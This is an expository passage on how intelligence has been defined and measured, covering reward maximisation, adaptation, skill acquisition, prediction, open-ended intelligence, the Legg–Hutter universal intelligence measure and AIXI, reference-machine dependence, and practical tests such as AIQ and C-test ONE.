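Silver and colleagues also recommend reward maximisation as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can handle roughly the range of tasks that people can. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object that a single number is inadequate as a reward. Animals have to eat, drink, avoid pain and get along with each other, and these aims conflict. Silver and colleagues had already written that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that there are sensible compromises that no weighting can reach.

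A small invented example shows why. A squirrel can feed in one of three places:

| Place | Food | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Open field | 10 | 0 |
| Burrow | 0 | 10 |
| Hedge | 4 | 4 |

If food has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, the field scores $10w$, the burrow scores $10(1-w)$ and the hedge scores 4. The field or the burrow always scores at least 5, so the hedge never scores highest. Yet a squirrel that wants some food and some safety should choose the hedge.

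The problem here comes from adding the scores, though, not from using a single number. If the squirrel's reward were the lower of its two scores, the hedge would earn 4 and the other places nothing. Vamplew and colleagues are right that weighted sums are too weak, but their larger claim holds only for preferences that violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, such as a strict ranking of safety above food.

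Their evidence from biology has a similar gap. They argue that pain and hunger can't share one reward signal, because an animal must respond to pain at once but can leave hunger for hours or days. But a single number could drop sharply with pain and slowly with hunger. Real animals do have many separate signals. For salt alone, they list taste receptors, internal signals related to ingestion and detectors in the blood. This is good evidence about how animals work, but weaker evidence about what a single reward could achieve.

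Their most practical point is that keeping separate records of food and safety helps an animal adapt to change. A squirrel that receives only a total of 7 can't tell how much came from food and how much from safety, so if a hawk moves into the area, it has to start learning again. A squirrel with separate records could give safety more weight and change its behaviour the same day.

None of this takes goals out of intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues want more than one reward, but they accept that a single one is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) rejects even that, and calls the idea a "reductio ad lucrum", or reduction to profit. Looking at definitions that don't start with success at goals helps to show whether intelligence needs them.

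### Adapting with too little to go on

AI researcher Pei Wang offers a popular alternative. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026), Wang defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to adapt to its environment while working with "insufficient knowledge and resources". Wang adds that adaptation is more about effort than outcome. An intelligent system makes the fullest use of what it has, but may still fail.

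Wang's definition works well for a doctor without equipment who comes across a road accident, does everything anyone could do, and loses the patient anyway. Under a definition based on success, the bad result would count against the doctor unless it could be explained away. Wang's definition also sensibly excludes a machine that plays noughts and crosses from a complete table of best moves. The machine never loses, but it has all the knowledge it needs and adapts to nothing.

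Wang's definition does worse with simple organisms. Chen points out that bacteria adapt, that some viruses can infect several host species, and that tardigrades (microscopic animals) survive freezing and crushing pressure. Wang could answer that these aren't information-processing systems in the relevant sense, but would then need to define that phrase. Chen also objects that adaptation is about the present and so leaves out planning. This objection is less convincing, since a squirrel that buries nuts in October is adapting to an environment that includes winter.

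Chen reports that Monett and Lewis (2018) surveyed experts, including AI researchers and engineers, about nine definitions of intelligence. Wang's definition got the most support, with 56% agreeing or strongly agreeing. The other 44% did not agree, and an expert can agree with one definition without rejecting the others.

Wang's definition is hard to apply without a goal, even though it doesn't mention success. A traveller who misses the last flight can adapt by finding a night train or by settling down on the airport floor. Which is better depends on her goal. If she has a meeting in the morning, it's the train, but if she was only going home to sleep, it may be the floor. According to Chen, Wang also counts it as adaptation when an agent changes its environment to suit its desires, which puts the agent's goals directly into the definition.

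### Learning new skills

According to Chen, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. To compare two systems fairly, we have to allow for what each already knew. This definition is useful for comparing a chess program with a child who picks up an unfamiliar board game in an afternoon. The program beats the child at chess every time but can't learn the new game at all, and most people would say the child is more intelligent.

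Chen cites research which found that children learn more efficiently than adults. Defining intelligence as learning efficiency would therefore imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Someone could accept this for raw learning ability, but it is a strange thing to say about a grandmother whose judgement keeps improving.

Chen also reads Chollet as assuming unlimited data and computing power. That would be an odd assumption for a measure of efficiency, which matters only when something is scarce. Chen's objection about learning curves is better. Suppose student A reaches 90% of full competence quickly and then slows down, while student B starts slowly but learns the final part faster than A. Which student learns more efficiently depends on how much competence we need, and we can't determine that from learning itself.

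The definition also needs someone to say which skills count, since a person could very quickly become very good at memorising number plates. Chollet, as quoted by Chen, answers that researchers should measure "a specifically human-like form of intelligence" and compare machines with humans. This is a reasonable choice for a benchmark, but it means that the tasks and the standards for doing them well come from human life.

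### Predicting and benefiting

Other researchers define intelligence as the ability to predict. They draw on the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who argued in 2013 that the brain's most important job is to predict what is going on around it and correct its errors. Prediction seems the least goal-like of these abilities. An astronomer who calculates the time of an eclipse to the second can't change the eclipse, but nobody thinks this makes the calculation less intelligent.

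But a weather forecasting system would count as intelligent on this view, which Chen finds hard to accept. The definition also has trouble explaining action. Halfway to class, a student realises that she will be late if she keeps walking, so she starts to run. Her ability to predict explains how she knew she would be late, but it doesn't explain why she ran.

An agent that cared only about accurate prediction might skip class and stay in a dark, silent room, where nothing would ever surprise it. Chen describes this "dark room problem" as an objection to a related theory, that brains work to minimise surprise. Anyone who defines intelligence as prediction faces a version of it. To rank the astronomer above the agent in the dark room, we have to say which predictions are worth making, and we can't decide that from accuracy alone.

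Chen defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". In Chen's example, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less olive oil until the price comes down. The other reserves the olive presses cheaply, rents them out when demand is high, and makes a fortune. Their predictions are equally good, but Chen counts the second person as more intelligent because she benefited more from hers. Chen calls this ability to benefit from predictions "gainability", and divides it into thinking of possible actions and judging how good the resulting states would be.

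Chen's proposal excludes the river, which reaches the sea without predicting anything. It also excludes a gambler who wins by luck, because the benefit has to come from the prediction. Chen says that the subject's own values determine what counts as a benefit, so a parent who works herself to exhaustion for her family can still be acting intelligently. A subject that ranks states from better to worse by its own values has a goal, in the sense used here. Chen's definition is therefore close to McCarthy's, with the added condition that the agent must achieve its goals through prediction.

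Chen concludes that the AI agents now in wide commercial use don't count as intelligent, partly because they lack gainability and partly because they make predictions only in response to an input. This is hard to reconcile with a booking assistant that predicts a missed connection and picks a different flight, since the prediction is accurate and benefits the traveller. Chen does allow the benefit to go to somebody else, but only if the subject values that person's interests. Whether the assistant counts as intelligent therefore depends on whether it values anything, the same question that arises about the thermostat.

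### How the definitions compare

Chen reached this proposal by comparing six existing definitions, using criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap was interested in how scientists replace a vague everyday concept with a precise one, as zoologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish. He thought such a replacement could be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. It should be similar enough to the everyday concept, exact, fruitful (meaning that it helps scientists find general laws), and as simple as the other three criteria allow. Defining intelligence as a person's time over 100 metres, for example, would be exact and simple, but it would fail the first criterion because it is unrelated to the everyday concept.

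Chen's verdicts, much shortened, are as follows:

| Intelligence is... | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what IQ tests measure | too narrow | mostly good | good for humans, doubtful for AI | poor |
| solving complex problems | mixed | poor: "complex" is vague | weak when nobody knows the answer | excellent |
| maximising reward | poor | "reward" differs for humans and AI | good only among AI systems | excellent |
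| adapting to an environment | too broad | can be high | no one can test every environment | very good |
| learning efficiently | poor | "learning" differs for humans and AI | satisfactory | weaker |
| predicting | leaves out action | "prediction" differs for humans and AI | high | excellent |

Chen's own definition ranks above all six on every criterion except simplicity. These rankings are one author's judgements, based on argument rather than measurement, and some of the arguments are weak. For example, Chen says that defining intelligence as reward maximisation overrates greedy agents, like a child who eats one marshmallow now when waiting would have earned her more. That is true only if we count each reward separately. Hutter adds the rewards up, and in his example with two options the greedy agent can have a lower expected total over ten tries.

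Chen's point about comparing humans with machines is much stronger. Suppose both play a puzzle game and we use the score to decide which is more intelligent. The machine's designers probably built it only to get a high score. The human may be playing mostly for fun, and may give up a few points to enjoy the game more. She then gets a lower score even if she achieves her own goal as well as the machine achieves its goal. So a definition based on success at goals needs either players who share a goal or some way to compare success at different goals.

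### Intelligence before there are goals

The four alternatives so far don't mention goals but need them in practice. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence The individuation of Intelligent Agents*, try to start without them. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Weinbaum and Veitas object that this definition assumes an agent already exists, is separate from its environment, and has a goal. Agents and their goals must first form, and Weinbaum and Veitas think the process that forms them is itself intelligent. In their words, general intelligence "never starts with solving a problem but much earlier", when the problem first takes shape.

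Some argue that it is absurd to try to avoid the difficulty by giving the agent a universal goal that includes every particular one, because any series of actions that serves some goals will defeat others.

They define open-ended intelligence as a process of "sense-making", which brings about a world of distinct objects and relations where there was none before. It belongs to a whole population of interacting parts, and those parts could be neurons, people or companies. For a population $P$ at time $t$, they write

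$$Int_t(P) = \mathcal{F}\big(I_t(P),\, OC_t(P)\big)$$

Here $I$ measures how well the parts fit together, in the sense that we can infer something about one by watching another. $OC$, or operational complexity, measures how many different things the whole population can do. $\mathcal{F}$ stands for some balanced combination of the two, and the paper calls the formula conceptual.

If the people in a room have no language in common and each behaves independently, operational complexity is high, but their actions don't fit together. Weinbaum and Veitas call this extreme stupid. If everyone recites the same text in unison, their actions fit together perfectly, but any one person could stand in for all the rest. Conversation falls between these extremes. People drift towards others who share their language, and groups form without anyone planning them.

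Values can form in the same way. When many buyers and sellers haggle over the same goods in different parts of a market, they start with very different prices. The prices converge as people learn what others are paying. Nobody was aiming at the final price, but everyone then uses it to decide what to do next.

This account handles well some cases that the other definitions skip. A baby who is starting to babble doesn't yet have the goal of speaking English, and a scientist may spend years working out what her question is. But a measure of coordination in a population is little help with ordinary comparisons, such as which of two chess players is more intelligent, or whether this year's AI system is better than last year's. Weinbaum and Veitas also admit that their concept "can never be spoken of clearly", which is a serious drawback in a definition.

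They also keep a role for goals. They write that fixing a goal gives an agent its own perspective on the world, and that it can operate intelligently only from such a perspective. So they agree with Hutter about agents that already have goals, but disagree with him about whether the process that produced those goals was intelligent too.

Even that process is hard to judge without assuming a goal. They describe how a mutated cell can become cancerous and be just as stable as a healthy cell while it damages the organ around it. We can't tell from stability alone that anything has gone wrong. We can call the tumour a failure only from the point of view of the patient, who wants to live.

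## Measuring intelligence by success across many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) avoid choosing a particular goal to judge intelligence by, and instead use every goal that a computer program can describe. They start from their verbal definition of intelligence, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and make each vague part of it precise. This gives every agent a single number, which they call its universal intelligence.

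### The goal arrives as reward

An agent can't pursue a goal it doesn't know about, so Legg and Hutter first need a way to communicate one. A designer could build the goal into the agent, but then each agent would have only one. An examiner could explain the goal in words, but many agents have no language, and verbal explanations don't work well with dogs. Legg and Hutter instead use rewards, as animal trainers do. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, and its environment determines what earns reward.

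Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50¢ coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. A correct guess wins both coins, and a wrong one wins nothing. The player is the agent, the guesses are its actions, how the coins land is its observation, and the reward is $1 or $0.

With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so guessing 1 earns 50 cents a round on average, while guessing 0 or 2 earns 25 cents. But if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, guessing 2 earns 64 cents and guessing 1 earns only 32. An agent that counts the heads will notice this after a while and change its guess.

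We can give the agent a different goal by changing only the game. If the game rewarded wrong guesses instead of correct ones, the same agent would have to learn to guess wrong. An examiner can therefore set any task by writing an environment for it.

This leaves out anything the agent wants for itself. A player who always guesses 2 because she loves seeing two heads, and doesn't care about the money, scores badly even though she may be getting exactly what she wants. Universal intelligence measures what an agent can do for whoever controls the rewards. That is probably what an engineer wants to know about a machine, but it fits people and animals less well. A low score is also ambiguous because the agent may have failed to solve the task or failed to find out what the task was. Legg and Hutter say of animal tests that these are hard to tell apart when reward is the only instruction.

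They concede that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that rewarded the agent according to the state of the environment. They put this system inside the environment partly for convenience and partly because an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum.

### Adding up the rewards

Legg and Hutter turn "ability to achieve" into a number by using the expected total reward, but this requires a decision about timing. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. The first agent is ahead after 100 rounds, with 90 to the second's 36, but behind after 1,000 rounds, with 900 to the second's 936.

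Researchers usually deal with this by discounting, so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives. If each round's reward counts for 95% as much as the previous round's, the agent looks about 20 rounds ahead, which is plenty for noughts and crosses but too short for some other tasks. Any fixed rate would be too short for something, and Legg and Hutter don't want a definition with an adjustable number in it. Instead, they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1:

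$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is the environment and $r_i$ is the reward in round $i$.

The Two Coins Game breaks this rule, because it can pay $1 in every round forever. We can fix it by making the prizes 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses 1 has $V = 0.5$, one that guesses at random has about 0.33, and one that always guesses 2 has 0.25. No agent can do better than 0.5, even though the prizes add up to 1.

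The fix also puts most of the prize money in the early rounds. An agent that needs ten rounds to notice that the coins are biased has less than a thousandth of the money left to play for. Other environments pay out more slowly, which gives agents that take longer to learn a better chance.

### Which environments count, and how much

Legg and Hutter define the "wide range of environments" as all computable environments. An environment is computable if a program can work out the probability of each observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. The coin game is computable because a program can easily work out the probabilities, even though it can't predict a toss. Legg and Hutter leave out incomputable environments because nobody could run one on a computer as a test, and most would have no structure for an agent to learn. The remaining set is still infinite. They argue that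 it includes the physical universe, as far as anyone knows, because no known law of physics is incomputable in this sense.

Legg and Hutter can't give infinitely many environments equal weight, because the weights would add up to zero or infinity. So they give simple environments more weight, and justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. Legg and Hutter want agents that prefer simple explanations to do well on average, and they will if simple environments count for more.

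They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, but a trillion random digits almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the digits themselves. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment $\mu$ has weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. This is also the chance of getting its shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit.

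The weight depends on how long a description the environment needs, not on how hard the environment is to do well in. For example, an extremely complicated environment has a tiny weight even if the agent gets the full reward whatever it does, including nothing.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving more weight to environments with shorter descriptions. The objection has some force because, even if we should prefer simple explanations of what we see, it doesn't follow that tasks with short descriptions matter more. Nursing a patient, for example, counts for almost nothing under these weights because it takes far more bits to describe than guessing coin tosses.

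The whole measure is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward is at most 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that there were only three:

| Environment | $K$ | Weight | Generalist's $V$ | Specialist's $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Second | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Third | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
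| **Universal intelligence** | | | **0.263** | **0.063** |

The specialist is perfect in the third environment, but this hardly helps, because the first counts 256 times as much.

Legg and Hutter compare real and imaginary agents in the same way. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is superb in one complex environment and useless elsewhere. They rank it below a very basic learner that only keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation. The basic learner improves if it remembers more than one step, since it can then handle a game that rewards it only for switching between "up" and "down".

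The agent improves again if it looks ahead. In another of their games, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then collect a larger one by sliding down. Resting for the first two rounds earns 3/64, while climbing and sliding earns 16/64. An agent that considers only the next reward will mostly keep resting.

These rankings are plausible, but Legg and Hutter argue for them informally and don't calculate any scores. They are also unsure where people would rank. They suggest that a person might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, because human brains are specialised for human senses.

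### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent that maximises $\Upsilon$ is AIXI, which Hutter had defined several years before the measure. In fact, he and Legg derived the measure from AIXI. Before each action, AIXI does roughly the following:

1. It takes every computable environment and checks how well it fits everything observed so far.
2. It multiplies this fit by the environment's weight, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, to get a probability.
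3. It considers every way the future could go and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

We can follow these steps in the Two Coins Game if we let AIXI consider only two possibilities, again with invented figures. Either the coins are fair, with $K = 3$, or they always land heads, with $K = 6$. The weights are 1/8 and 1/64, so AIXI initially treats fair coins as eight times as likely. Guessing 1 then has a 44% chance of being right and guessing 2 has a 33% chance, so AIXI guesses 1.

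Suppose both coins land heads. Fair coins do this a quarter of the time and the other coins always do, so fair coins are now only twice as likely as the others. Guessing 2 has a 50% chance of being right and guessing 1 has a 33% chance, so AIXI switches to guessing 2.

No computer can run the real AIXI, which considers infinitely many possibilities. To find the shortest program for an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter one, and some of these run forever. No general method can tell us which ones do, so no program can compute $K$ in every case. Even if we could compute $K$, working through every possible future would take far too long.

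A computable agent can still come as close to AIXI's score as we like. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it could store a table of what AIXI would do for a large enough number of steps, if somebody could supply the entries. This counts against the idea that stored answers can't help an agent much in unfamiliar environments. The table would be enormous, since it needs an entry for everything that could happen. In the Two Coins Game alone, the first ten rounds can turn out in 59,049 ways. But the table's size doesn't affect $\Upsilon$, and Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether a high-scoring agent is clever or just a huge table.

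### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A task that takes a page of instructions in one language may take a single command in another. Suppose we keep the three environments and both agents from the table, but measure complexity on a different reference machine, which gives $K$ = 5, 7 and 1.

| Environment | New $K$ | New weight | Generalist's $V$ | Specialist's $V$ |
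|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0.031 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Second | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Third | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **0.083** | **0.508** |

The specialist is now six times as intelligent as the generalist, although neither agent behaves any differently.

A theorem limits how much $K$ can change. Any reference machine can imitate any other if we first give it a translation program, so switching machines changes $K$ by at most the length of that program. But the weights are exponential in $K$. In our example, $K$ changes by at most nine bits, yet this multiplies the third environment's weight by 512.

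Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, and that nobody had found an elegant solution to this problem. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines are simple. On the same page, they listed "objective" among the measure's properties, saying it doesn't depend on subjective criteria.

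Leike and Hutter showed how bad the problem can get. (This is the same Hutter, so he was largely criticising his own theory.) They use slightly different definitions, with explicit discounting and a somewhat larger set of environments, some of which can come to an end. A "universal mixture" $\xi$ gives every environment in this set some positive weight, and choosing a reference machine is one way to choose the weights. $\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)$ is the intelligence of a policy $\pi$ measured with $\xi$, and $\overline{\Upsilon}_\xi$ and $\underline{\Upsilon}_\xi$ are the highest and lowest possible scores. $\pi^*_\xi$ is AIXI built with $\xi$. They proved three results about intelligence:

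1. Given any universal mixture $\xi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some universal mixture $\xi'$ satisfies $\Upsilon_\xi(\pi^*_{\xi'}) < \underline{\Upsilon}_\xi + \varepsilon$. An AIXI built with the wrong weights can score almost as badly as possible.
2. Given any AIXI policy $\pi^*_\xi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some universal mixture $\xi'$ satisfies both $\Upsilon_{\xi'}(\pi^*_\xi) \le \varepsilon$ and $\overline{\Upsilon}_{\xi'} \ge 1 - \varepsilon$. We can leave AIXI alone and rig the measure, so that AIXI scores near 0 while another agent scores near 1.
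3. Given any computable policy $\pi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some universal mixture $\xi'$ satisfies $\Upsilon_{\xi'}(\pi) > \overline{\Upsilon}_{\xi'} - \varepsilon$. Any computable agent can be almost the most intelligent there is, including one that does nothing.

The second result is the easiest to prove. Suppose AIXI's first action in some game is to guess 1. We can write an environment that gives no reward, ever, to any agent whose first guess is 1, and the maximum reward forever to all others. If this environment has 99% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and an agent that starts with a different guess scores at least 0.99.

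For the other two results, they use what they call a dogmatic prior. It gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some policy, such as doing nothing, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. If the policy is to do nothing, an AIXI agent with this prior keeps doing nothing as long as it expects some reward from that, so it never learns that deviating wouldn't have ended its rewards.

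The choice of machine does more harm here than in pure prediction, because an agent sees only the results of its own actions, and some actions can't be undone. A predictor that starts with strange assumptions still sees the correct answers, so changing the machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes.

Theorists also called AIXI optimal in a sense that doesn't require any weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is, in any set of environments that contains all of theirs. The property therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI even from a policy that always guesses 0 in the Two Coins Game. To see why, suppose a rival does better than our policy somewhere. At some point the two must act differently, and there is an environment that leads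 up to that point and then gives a reward of 1 forever for our policy's action and 0 forever for any other. The rival does worse in that environment. Since this is true of any such rival, our policy is Pareto optimal.

Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". They are right that the mathematics doesn't single out one ranking of agents. However, their proofs show only that terrible reference machines exist, and they agree that the ones they constructed are unnatural. If all the natural machines gave similar rankings, the measure would still be useful.

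Nobody has managed to define "natural". In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify the simplest machines by how short a program they need to imitate one another, but he proved that this method gives no answer. One could also require a short translation program between the chosen machine and some standard one, but somebody would have to choose the standard, and the requirement wouldn't exclude every dogmatic machine. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, a dogmatic machine needs only ten extra bits to imitate a normal one. The program for translating the other way is longer, but it should still be fairly short if the favoured policy is as simple as doing nothing.

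The weights set how much success in one environment counts against success in another, and someone has to choose them, as with the traveller's €500 for arriving late. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies the underlying assumption that all environments can be compared and added up into one score. AI researcher Ben Goertzel rejects this assumption in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). He holds that no single number captures intelligence, and that skill at achieving goals is one aspect of an intelligent system among several, including joy, growth and choice.

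### Attempts at a usable test

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody can compute $\Upsilon$, so researchers have looked for approximations. Ordinary IQ tests were not a good alternative because, according to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs in 2003 that got roughly human scores on them.

In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" test, which an examiner can stop at any point and still get an estimate. It used randomly sampled environments, and they wanted it to work for machines, animals and even extraterrestrials. In 2011 they and several colleagues tried small environments with three, six or nine states, random connections, and a reward that moved among the states along a fixed random path. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, report that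 humans did no better in these environments than Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of how good each action is in each state.

Hardly anyone would conclude that people are no more intelligent than such a table. Legg and Veness blame the environments, whose random patterns suit algorithms better than they suit people. They may well be right, but that means they judged the test by whether it gave the expected ranking.

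They built a test of their own, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). As the reference machine they used BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for random numbers. They generated programs at random and used each one as an environment. Short programs come up more often by chance, in just the right proportion, so the estimate is a plain average over $N$ sampled programs:

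$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

Here $\hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i}$ is the reward the agent collected in one run of program $p_i$. Legg and Veness discarded programs that took more than 1,000 computing steps in a round, because they couldn't tell which of these would ever finish. They also ran each program twice, once with all its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score about zero.

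They tested six types of agent, most of them on 10,000 samples. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the scores rose in this order:

1. an agent that acts at random
2. one that tracks only the average reward of each action
3. basic Q-learning
4. a more advanced version of Q-learning
5. a version that adjusts its own learning rate
6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI

Legg and Veness expected this ranking. In shorter runs MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly. The results changed little when the researchers varied the number of symbols on the machine's tape, the order of its outputs and the computing limit.

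This shows that the formula can produce sensible rankings on at least one simple machine that wasn't designed to produce them. But all the variants were small changes to BF, and most of the agents were related algorithms whose expected ranking was obvious. Legg and Veness call the result one data point. They also note that a Lisp-like machine would favour tasks about lists and a Prolog-like one would favour tasks about logical rules. The best complex machine, they say, would probably resemble the real world. Such a machine would be much harder to build, and its designers would have to decide which parts of the world to include.

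### The measure in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly starts from the formula and replaces it with something more practical. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on energy efficiency, swaps the infinite sum for a finite list of tasks, each with a difficulty weight and a score between 0 and 1. Anyone can compute this once the tasks and weights are chosen.

Legg and Hutter now treat their own measure as more of a guide than a test. They co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level. The report describes a hypothetical scale of intelligence that runs from human-level systems through superintelligent ones to AIXI, but doesn't use the score literally. It adds that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with the method for training a language model, not with the finished model, which has already seen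 a vast amount of data.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks that interest humans now or will in the future. They warn that a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. It would also mean giving up the original aim of a measure that isn't centred on humans.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, October 2026) goes further and makes human culture the reference machine. It introduced C-test ONE, a successor to a test that Hernández-Orallo had helped to design in 1998. The original asked people to continue letter sequences such as a, d, g, j, and rated each one by the shortest program that could produce it on a very simple computer. C-test ONE replaces that computer with a small language model.

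One sequence begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, which are the first letters of the chemical elements in order. To rate its difficulty, Hernández-Orallo looks for the cheapest hint that gets the small model to continue it correctly, such as "chemical elements". The difficulty in bits is

$$Kt = \min_{p}\left\{-\log_2 P(p \mid x) + \log_2 \tau\right\}$$

where $x$ is the visible part of the sequence, $P(p \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the hint $p$ after seeing it, and $\tau$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model processes in reaching its answer. A hint with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs 10 bits, and 1,024 tokens of work add another 10. Because this formula counts running time, it avoids the problem that makes $K$ incomputable, although the search for hints finds only an upper limit on the difficulty.

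An automated process generated 151 sequences, and 51 of them passed every check when the reference machine was Qwen3-14B, a model small enough to run on one modest graphics card. Twelve language models then tried to give the next five terms of each of the 51. Performance fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The models' overall abilities correlated fairly well (0.76) with an independent index of AI capabilities. The fitted success rate of the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, drops below a third at a difficulty of 190 bits, and the hardest sequence is at 380, so a weak model can help to set questions that much stronger models fail.

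The choice of reference machine still matters. With Qwen3-14B, the success rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 drops to a third at 105 bits and that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 94, so Haiku comes out ahead. When Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with Phi-4, another small model, the figures were 97 for Haiku and 125 for Flash-Lite. The ranking reverses as it did in the three-environment example, although this could partly be noise, because each machine certified a different and fairly small set of sequences.

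Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the sequences are in English and draw mainly on Western culture, and says that other reference models could change this. The test also consists only of sequences, so the models never choose an action that affects what they see next. It therefore can't measure exploration, which is needed for the playground slide but not for the Two Coins Game.

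## Separating intelligence from resources and luck

Money, strength and good luck all help people get what they want, so a definition of intelligence as success at goals seems to count all three as intelligence. If every flight is full, a traveller with enough money can charter a jet and get to her meeting on time without a clever booking assistant. *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, a chapter of an online book about AI, illustrates the problem by supposing that Bill Gates gives someone ten billion dollars. Her ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments rises enormously, but hardly anyone would say she has become more intelligent.

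### What the agent carries with it

Legg and Hutter's measure seems to deal with the gift already. It adds up an agent's rewards over all computable environments, and a bank balance isn't part of the agent. The dollars exist in only one of those environments and are worthless in the Two Coins Game or on the playground slide, whereas the ability to learn and plan can be used in all of them.

People have argued online about whether requiring success in "a wide range of environments", as the verbal definition does, is enough to separate intelligence from wealth. A billion dollars would have helped almost anyone, in any job and any country, between 1900 and 2020, which is a wide range by ordinary standards. Knowing when each American president was born and died helps in far fewer situations, yet people usually count factual knowledge as part of intelligence. So breadth alone isn't enough. The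 definition also needs to specify what belongs to the agent and what belongs to its environment, which the verbal version doesn't do.

The formal version of the definition separates intelligence from resources by treating an agent as a rule that turns a history of observations and rewards into an action. If the rule controls a powerful arm, the arm is part of the environment. Charisma is less clear, because a rule could include good social skills but not a handsome face. The separation is hardest to make for people, whose strength, charm and reasoning all depend on the same body. It makes more sense for software, which engineers can move from one machine to another.

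Even for software, computing power still counts as part of the agent. A chess program that looks ten moves ahead follows a different rule from a version that looks three moves ahead, and will generally score higher. If it looks further ahead only because somebody bought it a bigger computer, then the score again depends partly on money.

### Optimisation in bits

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to take resources into account directly. He first needed a measure of success, which Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, bases on how rare a result is. We list the possible outcomes, put them in the agent's order of preference, and work out what share of them are at least as good as the one that happened:

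$$\text{optimisation power} = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good}}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}$$

Suppose an assistant can choose among 1,024 routes, which the traveller ranks from best to worst without ties. If it books the best one, only 1 in 1,024 routes is at least as good, so its optimisation power is 10 bits. Booking the fourth-best route gives 8 bits, the 512th gives 1 and the worst gives 0. Each extra bit halves the share of routes at least as good as the one booked.

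This measure uses only the order of the outcomes, not their utilities. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky explains that he doesn't use average utility because each agent's utility scale has its own zero and unit, so averages can't be compared between agents with different goals. But using only the order ignores how much is at stake. In Yudkowsky's example, a single switch decides whether the world survives, and setting it correctly counts as one bit, the same as picking the better of two sandwiches.

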